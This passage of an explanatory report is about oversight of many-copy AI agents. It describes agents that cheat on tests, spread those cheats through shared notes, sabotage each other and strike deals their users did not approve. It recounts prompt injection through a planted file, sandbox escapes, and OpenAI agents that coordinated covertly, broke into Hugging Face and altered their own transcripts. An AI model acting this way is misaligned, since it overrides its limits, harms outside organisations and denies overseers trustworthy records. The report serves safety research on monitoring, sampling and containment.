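The habit carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The weights did not change, and the tendency to cheat was mostly in the context, which ends with the instance. But a shared record outlasts the agents that wrote it, so each new instance can pick up the habit again.

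The experiments all used one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They show how readily a cheat spreads once it exists, but give weaker evidence of how often one would arise in ordinary use.

### Whether copies share goals

Copies don't need to share goals to act alike and fail together. They share dispositions, such as persistence or a tendency to trust accepted work, but each takes its aims largely from whoever assigned its task.

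Anthropic tested this by giving three instances of the same model incompatible tasks. Each had to convert the same Python program to a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each of several models. The instances of every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down the others' programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. One instance of Opus 4.6 planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's defences would not target it.

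The agents' shared weights did not prevent the fight and probably made it worse, since all three drew the same hostile conclusion. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 never settled or ended by force, with one agent locking out the rest, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to intervene. Anthropic does not attribute the truces to greater capability alone, because Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace.

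Agents sometimes reach a truce that their users would not want. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest. The agent working in the Rust language looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. It won, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set them, though no person had agreed to the contest. Agents can use the same skill that helps them end a pointless fight to make deals with instances that have different instructions, as the pricing agents did when each was seeking its own profit.

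Agents can also adopt each other's goals. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI listed this behavior as one of the causes. Some agents objected to particular tasks on ethical grounds, but other instances of the same model carried on in their place, so the refusals did not stop the attack.

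Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, concludes from such cases that a large group of agents could start misbehaving at the same time if they all met the same trigger, such as a file in a shared code repository, even without a hidden goal that they pursue everywhere. Many arguments about dangerous AI assume such a goal, and a developer might argue that its model is safe because it lacks one. Anderson considers a shared trigger less dangerous than coordinated scheming but thinks AI companies underestimate the risk. He also cautions that the agents in July probably found each other's messages only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to sway.

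### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people could use very capable AI systems safely without trusting any one of them. He proposed dividing large tasks among many specialised services. Some would propose plans, others would look for faults in them, and people would choose. He reprints the part of the argument about collusion, where systems secretly cooperate to deceive the people who use them, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

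Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier, including few participants, similar histories and objectives, free communication, and a plan that works even if some refuse to join. Collusion is harder among many different systems with opposed roles and few channels between them, especially if one honest system can expose the rest. He thinks good engineering favours this second set of conditions anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics also produce better answers.

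Suppose that 20 systems check a piece of work, each has a 10% chance of reporting a deception, and one report is enough to expose it. If they decide independently, the chance that the deception stays hidden is 0.9^20, or about 12%. With 100 systems, it is about 0.003%. But if the systems are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 90% however many there are.

Drexler argues that designers can build groups of AI systems that would not collude. A common objection is that systems far smarter than people would find a way to cooperate if they all stood to gain from it. But he claims only that non-colluding groups are possible, and a group that would collude doesn't disprove that. Others add that developers would withdraw any system they caught lying, so each system has a reason to be the one that tells the truth. This incentive is weaker among copies, because a developer that withdraws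 a model also withdraws the instance that confessed.

The evidence from 2026 is consistent with Drexler's reasoning, but it shows that current practice is far from meeting his conditions. Companies run many copies of one model, give them shared files because that makes them more productive, and set them long tasks. Drexler recommended asking for single answers from systems with no memory of earlier rounds. The pricing agents were able to collude with only a public board. If models from different companies make errors as correlated as the forecasting studies suggest, even a system that combines them would be less diverse than it looks.

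The July incident counts against the hope that one member of a large group will speak up. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that, of roughly 1,200 agents, investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI and none that did. But the agents came from very few models, and nobody had assigned any of them to act as a critic. Vaid's results fit Drexler's view better, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported every faulty test, and two warnings were enough to stop nearly all copying of unlabelled cheats.

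How readily agents collude also depends on their training. Anderson reports that Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training Claude on business tasks and training it to resist hostile agents. It left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

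## How much of the work people can check

An adult reads English at about 240 words a minute. Someone who read for eight hours straight would get through about 115,000 words, or 150,000 tokens. One agent writing nonstop at 35 tokens per second would produce 3 million tokens a day, enough to occupy 20 such readers. A thousand such agents would produce 3 billion tokens a day, which would take one person 20,000 days to read. The insurer's ten supervisors could read about 0.05% of it.

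Those figures are upper limits, because real agents pause while programs run and a reviewer can skip most of their intermediate reasoning and look at the result. But a result is hard to judge on its own. If an agent receives 8,000 tokens of claim documents and writes a 1,000-token assessment, a supervisor can read the assessment in about three minutes. To know whether it is right, the supervisor also has to read the documents, which takes another 25 minutes. At that rate, one supervisor can check 17 claims a day. If the thousand agents each settle 17 claims a day, the ten supervisors can check 170 of the 17,000, or 1%, provided they have no other duties.

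The amount of work to review also grows faster than the useful results. At Ord's values of λ, 100 agents sharing a job write four to ten times as much as one agent would for the same result. Similarly, OpenAI says that code and experiments have multiplied in its own research, but that the overall pace of progress probably will not keep up because the process has many other bottlenecks.

Supervisors can ignore some of the extra work agents produce. When Cursor's agents built three versions of the same database component, a reviewer judging the product needed to inspect only the version that went into it. A reviewer judging the agents' conduct would need to check the unused versions too, because an agent can leak a customer's file while writing a program that nobody ends up using.

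### Reading a sample

Auditors who cannot read everything read a random sample. If they read a fraction s of the transcripts, each bad one has a probability of 1 − s of escaping. The chance that the sample contains at least one of k bad transcripts is therefore

1 − (1 − s)^k

| Bad transcripts | Reading 0.1% | Reading 1% | Reading 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
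| 300 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Sampling is more likely to find widespread problems than rare ones, so correlated failures are easier to find. If a forged invoice fools 300 of the insurer's agents, a 1% sample will probably include at least one of them, but if it fools only one agent, the sample will almost certainly miss it. Even when the sample includes the forgery, the supervisors have to recognise it, and by then the insurer will usually have paid.

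Finding no errors in a sample is weaker evidence than it looks. If the supervisors check 170 of the 17,000 claims and find nothing wrong, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 300 of the 17,000 are bad. There could still easily be 100 bad claims, because a 1% sample would miss all of them more than a third of the time.

The formula also assumes that a reader can recognise a bad transcript without seeing any others. Suppose that one agent updates a garage's bank details after receiving a letter, a second approves a repair there, and a third sees the approval and releases the payment. Each transcript looks routine. A reader would need to see all three to have a chance of noticing that the letter came from a fraudster. A 1% sample includes all three about once in a million times, and even then a different supervisor might read each one.

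The insurer can improve those odds by sampling whole cases, reading all the transcripts that involve the same claim or garage together. This method works when someone knows in advance what connects the transcripts. If agents influence each other through a folder that nobody thought of as a channel, their transcripts may have no claim number or customer in common.

### Ten bad transcripts in a million

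Alternatively, a monitor can read every transcript and send people only the ones it flags. Suppose a company has a million transcripts, ten of them bad, and a monitor that catches 90% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. The monitor catches nine of the bad transcripts but also flags about 10,000 good ones, so only about one in 1,100 flagged transcripts is bad. At ten minutes each, one person would need more than 200 working days to review them all.

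The false alarms cause nearly all of this work, so lowering their rate helps a great deal.

| Good transcripts wrongly flagged | False alerts | Real alerts | Working days to review all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 209 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 2 |

The table holds the catch rate at 90%, which is generous. Making a monitor less sensitive usually lowers its catch rate along with its false alarm rate, so the company would have fewer alerts to read, but more bad transcripts would go unflagged.

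Computer security teams have struggled for years to check all their alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that analysts in security operations centres receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. About 71% of people in these jobs experience burnout. Alerts about AI agents may take longer to resolve, because the reviewer has to understand the agent's work. At a bank that uses agents to vet new clients, for example, someone must decide whether an agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against the applicant.

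Anthropic built up a backlog of this kind in its own training. Its automated tools flagged training environments, the practice tasks a model learns from, that did not work properly or that a model could cheat on. A person then had to rule on each flag. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 faults were arriving faster than the company could filter or fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and during the freeze it flagged over 10% of them for problems.

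### The limits of attention

Reviewers become less alert as they work, which the arithmetic so far has ignored. Psychologists have studied this decline since 1948, when Norman Mackworth published experiments on people watching for brief, occasional signals. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the research that followed in *The vigilance decrement*. People detect fewer signals the longer they watch, and the decline is robust after the first half hour, though it often starts sooner. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* places it typically within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the loss in the first 15. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a fall of 15% in 30 minutes on a monotonous task.

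Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about why tired observers miss more signals. They may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may see it as well as before but grow more reluctant to report it. Klein and Feltmate suggest a third possibility, that observers stop looking for a while. In a review team, reluctant reviewers might improve if their employer stopped penalising false alarms, but this would not help reviewers whose minds had wandered.

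Rare signals are even harder to catch. In a 1960s experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, the target appeared on between 2% and 36% of trials, and observers caught a smaller share of the targets when they were rarer. In the alert queue above, fewer than 0.1% of the items are real. Transcripts are more interesting than disks on a screen, so the laboratory figures may not carry over exactly, but an analyst who has closed a thousand false alerts in a row is doing something very like a vigilance task. The company could add known bad transcripts to the queue, which would make targets less rare and give reviewers the feedback that helped Mackworth's observers.

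One person can also supervise only so many machines in real time. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, found that an experienced operator could efficiently supervise up to 15 unmanned aircraft. During their studies, they shifted from asking how many aircraft one person could control to asking how best to distribute missions among operators and aircraft. Giving the machines more autonomy helps, since manual control is the most tiring, but *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* notes that a supervisor still has to understand a lot of information from the swarm. The insurer has a hundred agents per supervisor. Fifteen is not a ceiling for office work, because a claims agent, unlike an aircraft in flight, can wait for an answer. But it does suggest that a supervisor with a hundred agents has little capacity to follow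 what each one is doing.

When a machine performs well, people can become worse at checking it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises decades of research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. Reliable automation encourages people to monitor it less. It also takes over the routine work that once gave them the practice they need to step in.

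### What people miss in AI-written code

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people check an AI agent's work by having 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On another two, it was wrong and failed an automatic check, with a comment explaining the problem. On the remaining two, it was wrong but passed the check. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

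People readily noticed the failures that the check exposed, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they left a defect in place, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a supervisor would have learned almost nothing by asking whether they were sure.

Time spent was a better guide to whether participants resolved a silent defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes where they did not, though part of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defect. Skill mattered too. Advanced programmers resolved 57% and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The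 samples are small, but they suggest that a visible failure improves attention only briefly.

Sampling also works less well when reviewers miss bad transcripts. If the insurer's supervisors recognised only 39% of the bad transcripts they read, reading 1% of all transcripts would be no more effective than reading 0.39% and missing nothing. Their chance of catching at least one bad transcript would fall from 63% to 33% if there were 100 of them, and from 95% to 69% if there were 300.

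People do worse when they have to make many small decisions. Claude Code used to ask its users for permission before most actions that could change something. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing human approval with its classifier, and the testers had less to lose than someone working on their own files. However, Anthropic's records of ordinary use support this result, since users approve 97% of permission requests.

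The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. Plans are bigger decisions and come up less often, and people seem to read them.

Evidence from real software projects is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of changes written by AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least ten such changes. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The typical delay before a review also grew, from 3.9 hours in each person's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, which may mean that agents' changes were piling up in a queue.

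Approvals of human-written code fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. They may have been right to approve more agent-written code, though, because the agents probably improved during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found that approval rises with experience, but it did not find the shift to lower-effort comments it had predicted.

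*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents on GitHub and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of those with a review, AI agents alone reviewed 59% and people alone reviewed 10%. In projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, 71% of agents' requests and 65% of people's received a review, and a person took part in about 30% of each. The low overall review rate therefore seems to be due more to which projects agents contribute to than to how reviewers treat agents' code. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' code were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% of their comments on human-written code.

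Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend to Yu and colleagues' data. Among agents' requests that projects accepted, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human-written code. But the rate of independent review depends on how the developer who gave the agent its task is classified. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, the rate is higher than for human-written code; otherwise it is lower. The counts therefore cannot establish whether oversight of AI-written code is getting stronger or weaker, and none of them measures how many faults the reviewers caught.

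There is some evidence that reviewing an agent's code takes more work per change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This increase is small compared with the growth in the amount of code.

### Anthropic's search of 141,000 transcripts

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for cases where Claude had reached the internet from a cybersecurity test that should have been sealed off. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained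 unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

The earliest of the three dated from April. Nobody at Anthropic or at the partner that built the tests had noticed, and neither had the two victims Anthropic could reach at first. For most of its tests, Anthropic had relied on automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterward. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six.

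No team of people could have done the search in a day. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would have needed about 12 years, and ten minutes would not have been enough, since each of the affected runs contained 10 hours or more of active work. Anthropic used AI agents instead because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In its later assessment, Anthropic says the agents missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering files for METR's independent investigation. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems.

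Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and subagent logs. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The first scan discarded 98% of the transcripts, but reviewing the remaining 9.2 million at ten minutes each would have kept more than 800 people busy for a year. People could check the most serious cases Claude reported, but they had to trust its reports on the rest. The missed set raises the separate question of how far people can rely on such a monitor.

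The search was also easier than oversight often is, because Anthropic knew what it was looking for. A simple program can find a public web address in a transcript, but reckless or dishonest reasoning has no comparable text to search for.

The search also came too late to prevent harm. In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

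### Limiting what agents can do

Overseers do not have to read everything if they can limit what agents are able to do. Employers do this with their staff. A junior claims handler cannot pay out a million dollars, so nobody needs to read all of the handler's emails to be sure it hasn't happened.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the equivalent for agents. A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer that restricts which files a program can change and which addresses it can contact. Putting Claude Code in a sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, because the agent could work freely inside the boundary and had to ask only before crossing it. The boundary also holds regardless of the agent's reasons. An agent cannot leak a password that never enters the sandbox, whether through malice, error or obedience to an attacker.

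The insurer could do much the same with money. Suppose it lets agents pay claims of up to 20,000 dollars by themselves, and 1% of claims are larger. The ten supervisors can then read the files for all 170 large claims each day. They read no more than they did with a random sample, but they now read the claims where a mistake would cost the most. Developers seem to want something similar. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on oversight of coding agents, reports that 11 of the 21 experienced users surveyed preferred to check in at key milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

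This works best when the insurer can list the dangerous actions in advance and a person can judge each one before it takes effect. It does not cover several kinds of harm.

Small errors add up quickly across many copies. If a shared mistake inflates each of the other 16,830 claims by 200 dollars, the insurer loses about 3.4 million dollars a day without any payment exceeding an agent's limit. The insurer therefore also needs a limit on the total paid by all the agents, or a daily comparison of the average payout with last month's. Either would catch this mistake without anyone reading a transcript. But a comparison can miss problems that don't affect the figure being compared. If agents made slightly lower offers to customers who wrote in poor English, every letter might look reasonable and the average payout would barely change.

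Agents can also do harm through channels they are allowed to use. Anthropic describes a case involving Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which runs inside a sealed virtual computer that could still contact Anthropic's servers because the product needs them to work. An attacker's file contained hidden instructions and the key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry any key other than the session's own.

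The seal also kept out the security software that companies run on employees' computers, so security teams could not see what the agent was doing inside and had to rely on logs retrieved afterwards. Tighter confinement can therefore leave overseers with less information when something does get through.

Automated tests can check every piece of work in almost no human time, but they have a similar gap. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were the faults that the tests did not cover. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that such tests scale poorly in real use and may not suit the task or the user's expertise. Agents can also learn to pass a test without doing the work, as Vaid's cheating agents did. And there is no test for many decisions, such as whether an insurer has treated a grieving customer fairly.

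Srikumar and Nguyen argue against constraining agents instead of monitoring them, because constraints assume "you can predict failures." Anthropic's own incidents support this. The company believed it had sealed its test environments, and it says it was relying largely on that one layer of defence. Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to use both constraints and monitoring, and to monitor most closely the agents that could do the most damage. An agent that checks loan applications, for example, needs closer monitoring than one that summarises meetings.

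Reviewing only the consequential actions also stops working if there are too many of them. The insurer's ten supervisors can barely keep up with 170 large claims a day, and a storm that doubled the number of claims would give them 340.

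## The OpenAI agents of July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to do either. The incident tests the argument that AIs can gain leverage over human overseers through numbers, because many instances acted together for days before their overseers noticed.

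### From the first message to the alert

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI started launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July, some with budgets large enough to run for days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

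On the evening of 8 July, one agent decided that its task was impossible and used an unapproved channel to ask other agents for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what became a shared message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 63,000 of these were messages, an average of nearly nine a minute over five days.

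Most of the messages were about ways to cheat on the test. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them. Early the next morning, a Saturday, the same agent got the first private data out of a Hugging Face server. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running commands on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

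| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since first message |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | First message on the main board | 0 |
| 9 July, about 02:00 | 53 agents have posted | 3 hours |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares Hugging Face credentials | 1 day 11 hours |
| 11 July, 04:38 | First private data from a Hugging Face server | 2 days 6 hours |
| 11 July, 16:07 | First commands run on a Hugging Face server | 2 days 17 hours |
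| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out | 4 to 5 days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | 7 to 8 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reaches OpenAI's staff | 10 days 13 hours |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the test runs | 10 days 19 hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | 11 to 12 days |

The alert came about ten and a half days after the first message. OpenAI's log records an agent writing to the channel seven hours before that message, at 16:01, which would make the delay 10 days and 20 hours. In either case, the attack on Hugging Face began and ended before OpenAI knew of it.

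Even then, OpenAI learned of its agents' involvement indirectly. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later concerned a separate set of actions against OpenAI's own systems. The companies realised they might be investigating the same incident only when responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

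The agents also kept going after the alert. In the five and a half hours before OpenAI began stopping the runs, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a server outside their sandbox. Some of the agents active that day ran on a different model and regained administrator access with material earlier agents had left behind. We would expect this from Vaid's results on shared records.

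Hugging Face noticed the intrusion much sooner. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used a language model to sort through its security alerts, and several related signals together revealed the attack. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own computers. It still did not know which model was behind the attack or who was running it.

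### Warnings before July

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. The first known note from one agent to others dates from 12 May, nearly ten weeks before the alert. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a shared software service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access. It rebuilt the service, which also erased the agents' messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board a day later.

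According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating, although others at the company had already seen the board. The failure was therefore partly due to poor judgement and information not being passed on, which more reviewers would not necessarily have fixed.

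The number of agents mattered more once the new board was running. Within six hours, 76 agents had posted almost 2,000 messages, so someone who saw the first message and waited until morning to ask a colleague would have been far behind. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident.

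### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the main board opened, a second agent arrived with the same impossible task and a much larger budget. The agent that had started the board gave it a file of notes, and the second agent began assigning work. METR estimates that the second agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July, when other agents were leading the attack on Hugging Face.

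Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. The group had leaders, then, but most assignments came from other agents, and stopping the coordinator would probably not have stopped the rest.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped running at the same moment, and activity fell sharply afterwards. METR does not know why they stopped, but suspects that some outside process ended them. OpenAI cannot have ended them in response to the attack, because it did not find out about the attack for another week.

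The agents also developed rules for working together. They claimed ownership of shared files, asked each other to hold off, and announced risky steps so that others could object. When the owner of one file went silent, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections, and replaced the missing file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Other attempts went badly. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step before going ahead. OpenAI calls the swarm "not a perfectly coherent intelligence" and quotes an agent complaining that another had ignored requests to pause and was blocking everyone else's work.

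Shared weights may have made this easier. METR often saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed to contain too little information to make sense. METR suggests the agents shared enough context because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. But the human investigators found many messages hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding text. A supervisor who had found the board in July might have needed hours to work out what it was about.

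### Agents that gave up their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to volunteer. One volunteer promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would help hundreds of others. The volunteer's reasoning suggests that it went ahead.

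This looks like the self-sacrifice in Shulman's superorganisms, but the volunteers often thought they had little to lose. Many believed the test's automated scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had seen an answer they were not supposed to see. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". But METR also saw agents help others with no benefit to themselves, and it did not notice any leaving the shared work to others. Sotala expected this co-operative advantage from minds without self-interest, though these agents still preferred work that also helped with their own tasks.

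METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. The clearest example is learning how the scorer worked. An agent stops running once it submits its work, so it cannot observe what the scorer does next. A few agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had stopped, and later agents used it to design better experiments. One agent could not have done this alone in any amount of time, although the usual returns formula assumes that one agent with enough time would get the same result as a group.

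Still, the group never found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Within hours of the board's opening, agents had worked out how to obtain the correct answers without solving the tasks. They did not submit them because they had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they got each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents could have received full marks on the first day without needing to fool the scorer.

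Besides their misconduct, the agents had a correlated failure. Many copies read the same paper and drew the same wrong conclusion about OpenAI's scorer, and newcomers picked it up from the board. Working together made the agents more capable but did not correct this mistake, on which most of their work depended.

### What the investigation took

Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They examined about 1,300 transcripts. Most were very long, and many ran to several million tokens. If the average was 2 million, the set contained 2.6 billion tokens, which would take one person 47 years to read at 150,000 tokens a day.

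The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, enough in principle to read the whole set in under seven minutes. But the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had to take much of it on trust.

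The investigators also lacked complete data on their first two visits. They had at most 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI supplied a much fuller set for the third visit. To test it, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had an AI analyst look for the agent that had written each one. The analyst found the exact action for 93 of them and a likely author for six more.

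They learned only on that last visit that agents had succeeded in altering parts of their own transcripts, in at least 96 cases (about 7% of the total). All were obvious, small-scale tests, although METR could not rule out subtler changes. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. The two statements may refer to different logs, but a supervisor who relies on transcripts would want to know which ones agents can change.

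Investigators still disagree somewhat about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's early view that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI gives a similar explanation. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. An AI analyst classified 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR did not have time to check these labels closely.

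The investigation also covered only 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the first message boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed without a note saying so. METR also admits that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in when it drafted the report.

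### How much was due to numbers

A few agents made the main discoveries in the attack. One found the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's systems, and another was the first to run commands there. They exploited previously unknown flaws, which takes skill that few people have. The agents were therefore dangerous because of their skill as well as their number. One agent with the same skills and enough time might have broken in alone.

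Running many agents at once made it more likely that one would succeed, and each success spread quickly among them. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face said that AI agents let an attacker test more routes and replace failed ones faster, and that they leave defenders with more evidence to interpret. A human team could also try many routes, but it would need many skilled people working through the weekend.

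The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had turned off safeguards that its customers' agents normally have in order to measure the models' full abilities. In a later experiment, agents with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT were over a hundred times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. This is good evidence that ordinary products are less risky, although OpenAI ran the experiment itself after the incident. It is less reassuring about research inside AI companies, where new models may run before they have such safeguards.

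Impossible tasks were another major cause. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs may be impossible to attack in the intended way. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and this 22% made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents can also encounter impossible tasks in ordinary work. The agent that left the note in May was doing a training task, not a hacking test, and was missing a file it needed, much as one of the insurer's agents might need an invoice that no longer exists.

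The results may also reflect the traits of one model more than those of copies in general. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents that reasoned longer were more likely to join the board. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined, although many of them may not have found the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 participants were at most 6% of them.

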